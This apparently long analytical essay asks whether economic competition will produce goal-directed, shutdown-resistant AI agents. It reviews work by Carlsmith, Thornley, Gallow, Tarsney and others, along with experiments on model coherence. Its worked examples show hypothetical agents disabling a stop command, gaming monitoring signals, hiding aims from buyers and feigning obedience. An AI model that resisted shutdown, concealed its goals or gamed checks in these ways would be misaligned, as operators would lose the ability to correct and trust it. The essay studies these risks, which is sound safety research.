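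Hendrycks anticipated this objection and answered that people in competitive industries choose what keeps them competitive instead of what they would ideally want, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can favor safety if customers, regulators and courts demand it. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power.

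They don't equate "domesticated" with "safe", since some breeders want vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "go feral" and start copying themselves without supervision.

Airliners are an unusually favorable comparison, though. The passengers are on the plane, so the people paying for the product share its dangers, and a crash is impossible to hide. Hendrycks instead uses the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in its diesel cars that lowered emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Owners had little reason to notice, because the harm was spread across everyone who breathed the fumes. Whether agents resemble airliners or diesel cars will vary by use, depending on who is harmed by their failures and how visible those failures are.

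Boudry and Friederich also consider agents that hide selfish aims from the people selecting them. They argue that an agent would do this only if it already had such aims, so using selection to explain where the aims came from is circular. This works as a reply to Hendrycks, but reinforcement learning on long tasks might accidentally produce the first such aims, and buyers could then end up favoring the agents that hid them best.

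### How much the person contributes

Shah had thought economic efficiency would push developers toward goal-directed AI. In 2019 he added that the argument applies to the person and the machine together. People have goals and want help with them, so the pair has to steer toward some outcome, but the machine doesn't have to do so on its own. For example, a person might decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent might plan only to the end of the day. Over a year the two could build a company without the agent ever planning more than a day ahead. Shah didn't think this was safe, because very powerful planning over a single day could do plenty of harm.

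He also doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning could easily produce the alternative. To train an AI CEO this way, developers would have to let the system run companies from start to finish many times, and each attempt would take years.

One reply, which Shah partly made himself, is that the owner will contribute less to decisions as the agent improves. Once the agent is much more intelligent than its owner, she will do best to delegate nearly every decision to it, and she may have to if her competitors do. If she approves its proposal unchanged every morning, the agent mostly determines what gets done over the year.

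This is convincing about decisions but less so about goals. Competition reduces the hours an owner spends supervising her agent, but not her interest in having the final say. An owner who leaves every detail of selling shoes to her agent may still decide next spring to sell hats, and she'll want an agent that switches. Shah made the related point that an assistant that pursues X only because its owner does, and turns to Y when she does, lacks the usual reasons to protect its pursuit of X.

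Some buyers may instead want agents that resist redirection. One of Shah's readers argued that people might trust an AI with fixed, verifiable values more than one controlled by a distant stranger. For instance, two companies that use an agent to hold a deposit would want one that neither of them can redirect. And if an agent obeys its owner, someone who steals her password can control it too. The demand for agents that resist redirection is mostly limited to narrow jobs.

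In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI would develop as a large collection of services instead of one general agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might test the designs or develop new services on request. Each would take a task, use limited time and resources, and deliver a result. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, but no service would need a goal beyond delivering its result. Drexler thought a general agent would add little for customers.

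Developers have since found that one large model can handle translation, coding and conversation, which counts against the idea that each service needs its own specialized system. Drexler was more accurate about how people would use AI. Companies often sell these general models as services, with a task, a spending limit and an end point for each job. But a long project needs thousands of such jobs in the right order, and someone or something has to notice when the plan has stopped working. A human coordinator may be the bottleneck in Gwern's economic argument, and a software coordinator is itself a long-running agent.

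### Pseudo-agents

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the economic value of goal-directed behavior as the first reason people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed. She accepts that such behavior is valuable but suggests that demand might stop at "weak pseudo-agents", which are good at bringing about particular outcomes but don't search for ways that would strike people as bizarre. A pseudo-agent for business travel compares fares, rebooks a canceled flight and argues about the refund. Customers probably wouldn't pay extra for an agent that also tried to gain control of the airline to lower the fare.

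Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that economic pressure clearly favors reliably achieving outcomes, which is all they mean by goal-directed; the agent need not be a utility maximizer. They focus on how hard the outcome is to achieve. Driving a car across town requires no strange methods, but a system that achieves something humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, must almost by definition find a new way to do it. They expect most of those new ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

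They also explain why customers would keep asking AI to do harder tasks. Suppose one political party uses AI to place its advertisements and wins an election. By the next election both parties have the technology, so winning is harder, and an ordinary pseudo-agent that was good enough the first time may no longer be.

A commenter replied that "reliably" already includes control. People want power they can direct, and modern cars are both more powerful and safer than early ones. This is a good point about what customers mean by the word, since nobody would call a car reliable if it always drove to the first address entered, even after the driver changed her mind.

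Whether a hard task leads to manipulation or a grab for resources depends largely on how wide a range of options the system searches, as it did for Armstrong's tools. A system that designs new proteins can search through shapes no chemist has considered, even if using a bank account is not one of its options. Jenner and Treutlein's argument is stronger when the task itself is to change how people or institutions behave, as in the election, because manipulation is then one of the useful options.

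### Paying for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect companies to pay for control out of self-interest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive errors to be worth deploying. Their idea of control includes restricting an agent's permissions, auditing its records, monitoring it for unusual behavior, and installing automatic cut-offs like circuit breakers, as well as having a person approve each action. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work instructing and supervising AI systems.

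The robotaxi company Cruise is a case in their favor. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But much of the pressure on Cruise came from a regulator, and the accident happened on a public street. A software agent that quietly overcharges a supplier may never attract that kind of attention.

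A company also has to persuade others to deal with its agent. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Bryan (2025) ranks five hurdles from easiest to hardest. The company must explain the task to the agent and make sure the agent tries to do it. The agent must succeed even though other people and agents react to what it does, and it must get information or help from people who may have reasons to withhold it. The hardest hurdle is getting permission for the agent to act from partners, vendors, customers and regulators. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that two agents had negotiated, and whether the signer should be liable for terms no human could fully understand.

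The last hurdle in particular favors bounded agents. A supplier is more likely to accept an order from an agent with a known owner and a spending limit than from one that could do anything. Bryan treats most of these frictions as problems to solve, and he compares agents to tractors. Tractors transformed agriculture only after farmers had new plows, mechanics, grain silos and larger farms, which took decades. Some of today's demand for narrow agents may likewise come from institutions that haven't adapted yet, and could fade once they do.

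### Adviser, limited delegate or free hand

Bryan was commenting on *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who imagine giving an AI agent $100,000 to set up a web store and telling it to earn $1,000,000. He notes that getting the AI to do what its owner meant resembles a standard problem in economics, in which a principal relies on an agent who doesn't want exactly the same thing. Economists have studied for decades how much freedom the principal should give the agent.

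For example, a shop owner might need anywhere from 0 to 100 crates of stock, with every number equally likely. Her agent can work out the right number but is always biased toward ordering a few too many, perhaps because its training penalized running out. Her loss is the square of the error, so being off by 20 crates is four times as bad as being off by 10. The table gives her average loss under each of her four options.

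| Arrangement | Agent wants 10 too many | Agent wants 30 too many |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the agent and orders 50 | 833 | 833 |
| The agent advises, and she can't check the advice | 308 | 833 |
| The agent orders, up to the best cap | 87 | 540 |
| The agent orders freely | 100 | 900 |

The adviser does badly because it has a reason to exaggerate and the owner knows it. If it wants 10 crates too many, she can trust at most a rough hint about whether she needs few or many, and if it wants 30 too many, she can't trust even that. A delegate with a cap does better because it uses what it knows when the shop needs little, and the cap (90 crates in the first case, 70 in the second) limits its overordering when the shop needs a lot. If *b* is the excess as a fraction of the whole range, an uncapped delegate's average loss is *b*², and a capped delegate's is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, for *b* up to one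 half. The cap always helps, but less as the delegate's aims get closer to the owner's.

This supports the skeptics, with qualifications. Buyers have a reason to limit an agent as long as its goals differ slightly from theirs, and to loosen the limits as they come to trust it. But the model assumes that the buyer knows how biased the agent is. If the agent can make itself look better aligned than it is, the buyer will give it looser limits than its actual bias warrants.

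The adviser also beats every kind of delegate if she can easily check what it tells her. If the agent shows her the sales records and she can see from them that she needs 62 crates, she orders 62 and loses only the time she spent looking. An adviser like this is roughly what Karnofsky calls a tool.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, David Rothschild draws a similar line for shoppers between an agent that assists, for instance by searching for a washing machine and presenting a few options, and one that also negotiates and pays. The first only has to beat what the shopper would have found alone. Once an agent can commit her money, a mismatch between its aims and hers can cost her much more. Rothschild also observes that people often don't know quite what they want until they see the options. Talking to an adviser is then useful in itself, and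 handing over the decision would lose that benefit.

At the other extreme, Rothschild expects new markets in purchases worth less than a cent, where a person's time would cost far more than the goods. Nobody will approve such purchases one by one, though the owner can still set a daily budget.

### Who pays when it goes wrong

The earlier calculation about whether to keep a human reviewer assumed that the firm would bear the whole cost of any mistake, but firms often bear only part of it.

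Suppose a freight company uses an agent to book shipments. With a person approving each booking, it earns $10 per shipment. Without approval the agent works faster and earns $12, but in one shipment out of 20,000 it sends dangerous goods by the wrong route and causes $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5 per shipment, for an extra $2 of earnings. If the company pays a share *s* of the damage, dropping approval is worthwhile when the probability of an accident is below

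*p* = 2 / (*s* × 100,000).

| Share of the damage the company pays | Its expected loss per shipment | Its net gain from dropping approval | Break-even accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 | −$3 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 40% | $2 | $0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | $1 | +$1 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that pays for all the damage keeps the approval step, while one that pays for only a fifth drops it, even though both have judged the risk correctly. Dropping it earns the second company $1 per shipment and costs other people $4.

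A company may pay only a fifth of the damage it causes because the law doesn't make it compensate everyone it harms, or because it has little to lose. A startup with $20,000 in assets that causes a $100,000 accident goes bankrupt and leaves the victims to bear the other $80,000. Established firms with valuable reputations therefore have more reason than newcomers to want bounded agents, but competition from those newcomers makes their caution less dependable. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would make a firm pay a larger share of the damage, moving it up the table.

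Making companies pay the full cost of their accidents doesn't completely solve the problem either. Suppose each company books 5,000 shipments a year. In any one year, about 78% of the companies that drop approval have no accident, and each finishes $10,000 ahead of a cautious rival. Investors who look only at that year's results will favor those companies. After five years, only about 29% are still accident-free, but some cautious rivals may have closed by then. Even a firm with a great deal to lose can badly misjudge this kind of risk. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million because of a fault in its own software.

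Approval is expensive because somebody has to do it for every shipment. Suppose a working stop button costs half a cent per shipment and prevents only one accident in a hundred. It saves the fully liable company five cents per shipment and the company that pays a fifth of the damage one cent, so both should buy it. The commercial case for correctable agents is therefore considerably stronger than the case for making them wait for permission, and correctability is the property a maximizer would lack, according to the off-switch rebuttal. The main difficulty is Hendrycks's entangled agent, because nobody wants to press a working stop button if it shuts down the whole warehouse.

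### Competing without an agent

Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid the trade-off by building very capable AI that isn't an agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. Another part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by probability. If two equally probable theories put a drug's risk at 1% and 21%, the system answers 11% and can also report how far apart the two estimates are.

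The design treats what people write as something to explain. If a manufacturer says on its website that its drug is safe, the system learns that the manufacturer wrote this, and has to work out whether the drug being safe is the best explanation for the claim. Training rewards the system for accurate probabilities, not for pleasing users or changing the world, so in principle it has no goal that a shutdown would block.

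A machine that only answers questions can't book shipments, so it would lose that work to agents. Bengio and colleagues also propose using it as a guardrail. An ordinary agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. In the freight example, a guardrail that caught 90% of the accidents would reduce the expected damage from $5 to 50 cents per shipment. Dropping human approval would then earn even the fully liable company an extra $1.50 per shipment, before the cost of the guardrail. If the guardrail also wrongly blocked one shipment in ten, the company would lose $1.20 of that gain and keep 30 cents.

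A good guardrail could therefore sell well, but largely because it would let companies profit from autonomous agents where they would otherwise have kept a person in charge. Each shipment would be safer than with an unguarded agent, but many more agents would act without human approval.

Scientist AI is still much closer to a research program than to a product. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still discussed it as a theoretical alternative to agents. Its first commercial test would probably be as a guardrail. It would have to catch more accidents, or raise fewer false alarms, than the cheaper option of having an ordinary language model check the agent's work.

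## Which rebuttals need which kind of agent

Guardrails, spending limits and stop buttons help only if the agent doesn't work around them, and the old rebuttals predict that it will. But the rebuttals don't all assume the same agent. Between them they draw on five traits:

- The agent cares about outcomes beyond its task. A coding agent like this would mind what happened to the program after it handed over the fix.
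- Its goal has no time limit, so a shutdown next year counts as a loss even if today's work is done.
- It always wants more, because a higher score or greater certainty of success is always better.
- It plans with knowledge of its own situation. It knows that it is a program, who can stop it and how.
- It prefers not to be changed, since an agent that wants X can expect less X if someone retrains it to want Y.

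An agent's knowledge of its own situation is an ability, while the other four traits concern what the agent wants. Competition readily produces abilities. A company that wants an agent to manage its servers needs one that knows what a server is and who has the administrator password. The company has no such obvious reason to pay for an agent with any of the other four traits.

| Proposal | Standard reply | Traits the reply needs | Does competition supply them? |
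|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | It can't finish if it is off, so it prevents the shutdown | A goal that extends past the moment of shutdown; knowledge of its situation | The knowledge, yes. Long projects favor such goals, but buyers also want working stop buttons |
| Give it a limited goal | It is never certain of success, so it keeps gathering resources to make sure | No time limit; always wanting more | Mostly no, because customers pay for the extra work |
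| Let it only answer questions | It picks answers for their effect on the reader | Caring about outcomes beyond the answer; knowledge of its situation | Partly, where developers train on users' reactions |
| Tell it to obey | It understands the order but has other goals and protects them | Caring about outcomes beyond the task; preferring not to be changed; knowledge of its situation | Buyers want obedience, but training may produce only the appearance of it |

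Of the rebuttals, the reply to limited goals depends most on the agent being a strict maximizer. If someone asks a maximizer for a hundred paperclips, it can never be completely sure it has made exactly a hundred. A recount that raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only 0.0009 times the value of success, but no other action would gain more, so it recounts and then builds better instruments to recount with.

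This stops working when effort requires the agent to give up something it cares about. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Customers also discourage excess effort, because they have to pay for an agent that spends all night recounting paperclips.

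In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) counts even a system that can only answer questions in text as a planner if it selects its answers to promote an objective. He doesn't count one that merely writes a business plan on request, and companies can sell that kind of system for most of the jobs that people now give to chatbots.

The reply to "tell it to obey" contains two claims. The first is that giving an instruction doesn't guarantee the behavior. *If Anyone Builds It*'s online supplement points to models that make up an answer after being told to say "I don't know", apparently when an invented answer looks more like the text they learned from. A bundle of habits can easily fail this way, so this claim doesn't need a maximizer. The second claim is that an AI may understand exactly what people want and comply only while doing so serves its own goal, which has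 to be something beyond the task. In Carlsmith's example, agents trained to get bananas behave well because people hand out bananas for good behavior.

It is less clear whether such an agent would also protect its goal from change. Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean toward keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to one's ends, doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

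### A migration due on Friday

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its databases to new servers by Friday. The agent values a finished migration at 100 points and everything else at zero. It will finish if it keeps running, but the operators may shut it down first, with probability *q*. If it leaves the stop command alone, it expects 100(1 − *q*) points. If it could evade shutdown with certainty and without losing any points, it would expect 100. So evasion is worth 100*q*, or 20 points if *q* is 20%.

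That figure is the maximum. An attempt that works half the time only cuts the risk of shutdown to 10%, which is worth 10 points. The attempt also takes time. If it lowers the agent's chance of meeting the deadline from 100% to 88%, the agent gets 0.9 × 88 = 79.2 points, slightly less than the 80 it would get by doing nothing. So a maximizer with a tight deadline may leave the stop command alone because interfering with it would take too much time.

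Suppose the goal ends with the session. The company runs the agent one day at a time, and the agent's only goal is to move that day's 20 databases. A shutdown in the evening doesn't affect that goal, so the agent has no reason to evade one. A 20% chance of shutdown at noon, with ten databases left, means two fewer databases moved on average. The agent would give up at most two databases, or less than an hour's work, to remove that risk, and it would never spend Monday preparing for a shutdown on Wednesday.

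The plan still has to carry over from one day to the next. The agent can read a file of notes each morning, which allows its goal to stay limited to that day. But if the company finds this clumsy and trains an agent to care about the whole week, the first calculation applies again.

### An agent with no preference about stopping

Elliott Thornley, who disputed the coherence theorems, wants to remove the incentive even for agents with long-term goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his proposal and the theorem behind it. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

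The theorem shows why this is difficult. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backward from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

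An agent with a preferential gap between being stopped and continuing could avoid both. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The migration agent would prefer moving 60 databases by Wednesday to moving 55, and moving 100 by Friday to moving 95. It would have no preference between moving 60 by Wednesday and moving 100 by Friday.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues turned this into a training method, which Thorstad describes. They score an agent on two measures:

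Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × *C*(*l*)/*C*\*(*l*),

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*).

Here P(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*, *C*(*l*) is how much the agent can expect to get done in a run of that length, and *C*\*(*l*) is the most that any agent could expect to get done in it. Usefulness is highest when the agent does as well as any agent could in whatever time it has. Neutrality is highest when all possible lengths are equally likely.

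Suppose the operators are 50% likely to stop the migration on Wednesday evening. On Monday, the agent could spend two hours disabling the stop command, but it could otherwise migrate five databases in that time.

| | Moved if it stops on Wednesday | Moved if it runs to Friday | Average moved | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the stop command alone | 60 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
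| Disables the stop command | (cannot happen) | 95 | 95 | 0.95 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the number of databases disables the command, because 95 is more than 80, while an agent that does well on Cullen's measures leaves the command alone. In the experiments, small agents collecting coins on a grid learned to score close to the maximum on both measures. A coin grid is very different from a company's servers, so this shows that the idea can work in training but not much more.

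### Whether such an agent could compete

Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents get less done. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to get three more and reach extra coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Similarly, if 20 of the 100 databases were left on Friday evening and the migration agent could extend its own run to Saturday, an ordinary agent would always do so and finish them all. The neutral agent would do so half the time and finish 90 on average. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

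But the agent loses this work only because it decides how long it runs. If the company's scheduling software sets the run time instead, a neutral agent can work as well as any other while it is on. Many software jobs can be set up this way. This is harder to arrange for an agent that has to renew the lease on its own server, or a robot that has to decide when to recharge. Customers would notice if those stopped at random, and developers would have good reason to train the neutrality out of them.

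Thornley's design is therefore most likely to survive competition in jobs with fixed hours, where shutdown resistance was already a smaller worry. A company that gives an agent a six-month project and leaves it to keep itself running would gain the most safety from the design, but the design would also put that company at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

Thorstad also doubts that buyers need to accept this tradeoff. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks, because the request changes what the dog prefers. A request to shut down also gives the agent information, since operators rarely stop a migration for no reason. Suppose the agent values a clean migration at 100 points and a corrupted one at −1,000, and at first thinks corruption is 1% likely. Continuing is then worth 99 − 10 = 89 points. If the request raises that probability to 20%,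 continuing is worth 80 − 200 = −120 points, so the agent does better by stopping, which is worth zero.

This works only if the agent cares whether data gets corrupted and trusts its operators' judgment. An agent that cares only about finishing the task would ignore the warning, and one that was sure the operators had made a mistake would keep going. Competition encourages concern for data, because customers lose money when an agent corrupts theirs. But it may weaken trust in the operators, since a more capable agent will more often be right when it disagrees with them.

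### Carlsmith's case without a maximizer

The defenders can give up the strict maximizer and still have an argument. Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, deliberately avoids relying on utility functions. He considers systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
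- They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He calls this agentic planning.
- Their model is good enough to work out what would happen if they gained computing power or stopped people from turning them off. He calls this strategic awareness.

The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or the same in every situation, and the system may plan only some of the time. So a bundle of heuristics can qualify if some of them amount to planning.

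Carlsmith argues that a system with these properties can recognize when power would help with its objectives. If its objectives are wrong, we should expect it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, at least in some situations. Suppose the migration agent has learned to turn every light on the monitoring screen green, because green lights went with good work in training. With administrator access, it could change the lights directly. It can work that out without ranking all possible outcomes.

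Carlsmith cites an early experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Both teams learned to seize blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place, although nobody had rewarded either team for handling objects. Carlsmith grants that this was a very simple world and that it isn't clear how much the agents planned.

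Competition is much more likely to produce the kind of agent this argument needs than to produce a maximizer. Carlsmith's strongest reason to expect such agents is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for running companies, experiments and campaigns. Models trained on huge amounts of internet text also learn a good deal about their own situation, whether or not anyone wants them to. Carlsmith expects demand for agents with long-term objectives because companies and governments have such objectives.

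Dividing the work among narrow systems may not avoid this. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that hands out the tasks. Together they plan how to raise earnings, even though none of the four is trying to do so. He also cautions that people have often been wrong to claim that machines will need an ability because humans use it for a task, which applies to his own case too.

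The argument depends on the objectives being wrong, which competition alone doesn't establish. Even a system with wrong objectives might not seek power. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power only to town A. It might plan cleverly for town A without considering whether to seek more control. Developers penalize power-seeking when they see it, so training could produce many systems like this. Carlsmith doubts that producing them would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking a strategy that, according to its own model of the world, would help.

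He also answers the objection that most people don't seem to want much power. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. How much power an agent seeks depends on how easily it can get that power, and a more capable agent can often get it more easily.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. His version is the defenders' best fallback, but it predicts less than the old rebuttals did. It implies a tendency that training, circumstances or a small payoff can cancel on its own, whereas the off-switch calculation implied resistance at odds of a thousand to one.

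### How far instrumental convergence goes

Carlsmith's argument still depends on the claim that power is worth pursuing for most objectives. Gallow stresses that power isn't worth pursuing just because it is useful to have, since pursuing it takes time and may fail.

To test whether most objectives would justify the attempt, he imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either of them. With three or more options, it leans toward those that leave less to chance. If the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes are P₁, P₂ and so on, and the desires follow a bell curve, then how widely the option's value to the agent can vary is proportional to

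√(P₁² + P₂² + …).

This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin flip and about 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes. An option whose value varies widely is more likely to be the best one, and also more likely to be the worst. This doesn't especially favor survival, because a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive.

Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires, when they face a series of choices, lean toward preserving those desires and keeping later choices open. He finds no such bias toward surviving, gaining resources or improving themselves, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's warning only weakly.

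In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original claim. He treats power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, a random utility maximizer is more likely to choose it than the other. If it widens the range in every direction, the maximizer is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a living agent can do nothing and get the same result as a dead one, but can also do other things.

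Tarsney and Gallow reach different results on survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. For Tarsney, being switched off and staying on without doing anything can lead to the same outcome. Gallow lets the agent care about which of the two it chose, so each option offers something the other doesn't. Tarsney's description fits an agent that cares only about whether the databases have moved, but customers often want one that also cares about how it moved them, for example without touching anyone's permissions, and Gallow's description fits that agent.

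Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose, because which of two positions is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 50% and leaves the rest at about 17% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it hates. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with a 50% chance instead of 33%.

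Neither philosopher models training, and real agents don't get their desires at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar try to account for training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, every function that favors shutdown has a counterpart that gives the same reward to a state the agent can keep returning to, and an agent that cares enough about the future prefers the repeated reward. With three such states, at most one function in four favors shutdown.

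Thorstad objects to the assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. He is right that training generalizes, so the proportion of possible functions is weak evidence about the agent that developers get. But this doesn't show that training generalizes correctly to shutdown, which may be rare in the training data.

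Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which almost any maximizer would want. Convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This complicates the argument from competition, which relies on a market full of rivals to make agents coherent. Those rivals also make a grab for power less likely to be worthwhile, unless one agent gets far enough ahead of them.

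## Experiments on consistency and goal pursuit in trained models

Researchers have tested trained models for some of the properties that these arguments rely on. Some report that models become more coherent as they get larger, while others report nearly the opposite. Much of this disagreement arises because people use "coherence" to mean three different things.

Giving consistent answers, finishing long tasks and keeping a goal across contexts are different properties. Suppose a company asks an agent thirty times how it would move a hundred databases. The agent gives consistent answers if it proposes the same plan every time, and it can finish a long task if it then moves all hundred. It keeps a goal across contexts if it still steers toward completing the migration after someone gives it an unrelated job. A broken calculator that returns 7 for every sum has only the first property, and a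 good contractor who forgets each job once it is done has only the second. The old rebuttals depend mostly on the third, which is the hardest to test.

### The same mistake or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make consistent mistakes. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. A capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a system with no stable goal should fail differently from one attempt to the next. To tell these apart, the researchers split a model's error into two parts:

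error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with the variances and the errors each added up over all the questions in a test. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time and 1 if its answers are right on average and only the scatter is wrong.

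Suppose two models each answer a five-option question ten times and get it wrong eight times. One gives the same wrong answer all eight times, and the other gives each of the four wrong answers twice. The table uses the Brier score, one of the study's three error measures, which here is 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
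| Repeats one wrong answer | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| Scatters over four wrong answers | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |

Both models would get an ordinary test score of 20%. The model with scattered answers reaches only 50% because its average answer is also far from the right one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. They collected at least 30 answers per question on most benchmarks. These included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and the researchers record which of the project's tests its code passes. They also used questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. On the multiple-choice questions, they let the frontier models give a probability for each option, so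 that a model could spread probability over several options instead of guessing one.

The clearest result was that errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer. This held on every kind of test, whether the researchers measured length in words of reasoning or in actions on a coding task. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. According to the off-switch rebuttal, a maximizer would calculate the same response each time, so Sonnet 4 looks much more like a bundle of heuristics. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because if only one run in a hundred resists disconnection, an operator running ten thousand copies will still have about a hundred that resist.

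The effect of model size was more mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

The researchers saw the same pattern in a toy experiment. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got bigger, they got better at aiming for the lowest point faster than they got better at reaching it reliably. This bears on the defenders' second step because the models learned the right target before they learned to pursue it steadily. But the researchers chose that target and gave the models perfect examples of how to reach it, so the experiment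 can't show whether a model would pick up a wrong goal from messier training.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces scatter. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If the scattering model in the table averaged eight attempts, its variance would drop from 0.80 to 0.10 and its error-incoherence from 50% to about 11%. This works for exam questions, but a company can't send eight different payments to a supplier and average them, so an agent acting in the world has to catch its mistakes as it goes. Larger reasoning budgets helped a little, possibly because they left more room for such corrections, though they didn't help Sonnet 4.

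Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. As models improve, both variance and the model's departures from its training objective should shrink, and any flaw in the objective would then cause most of the remaining error. So their results are a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking, which MONA tries to prevent.

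### Is a smarter animal a messier one?

The idea for the study came from a small survey by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He doubted that greater intelligence makes anything more coherent, since people are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth and constantly undermine their own plans. He asked four volunteers to list 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. All the participants had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Within each category of living creatures, organizations and AI models, the second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

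The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but very little about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein took this as a sign that they had read the question differently. The question was open to different readings because it covered both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both counts, but a large company that pursues forty aims with reasonable efficiency does badly on the first and perhaps quite well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may find a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

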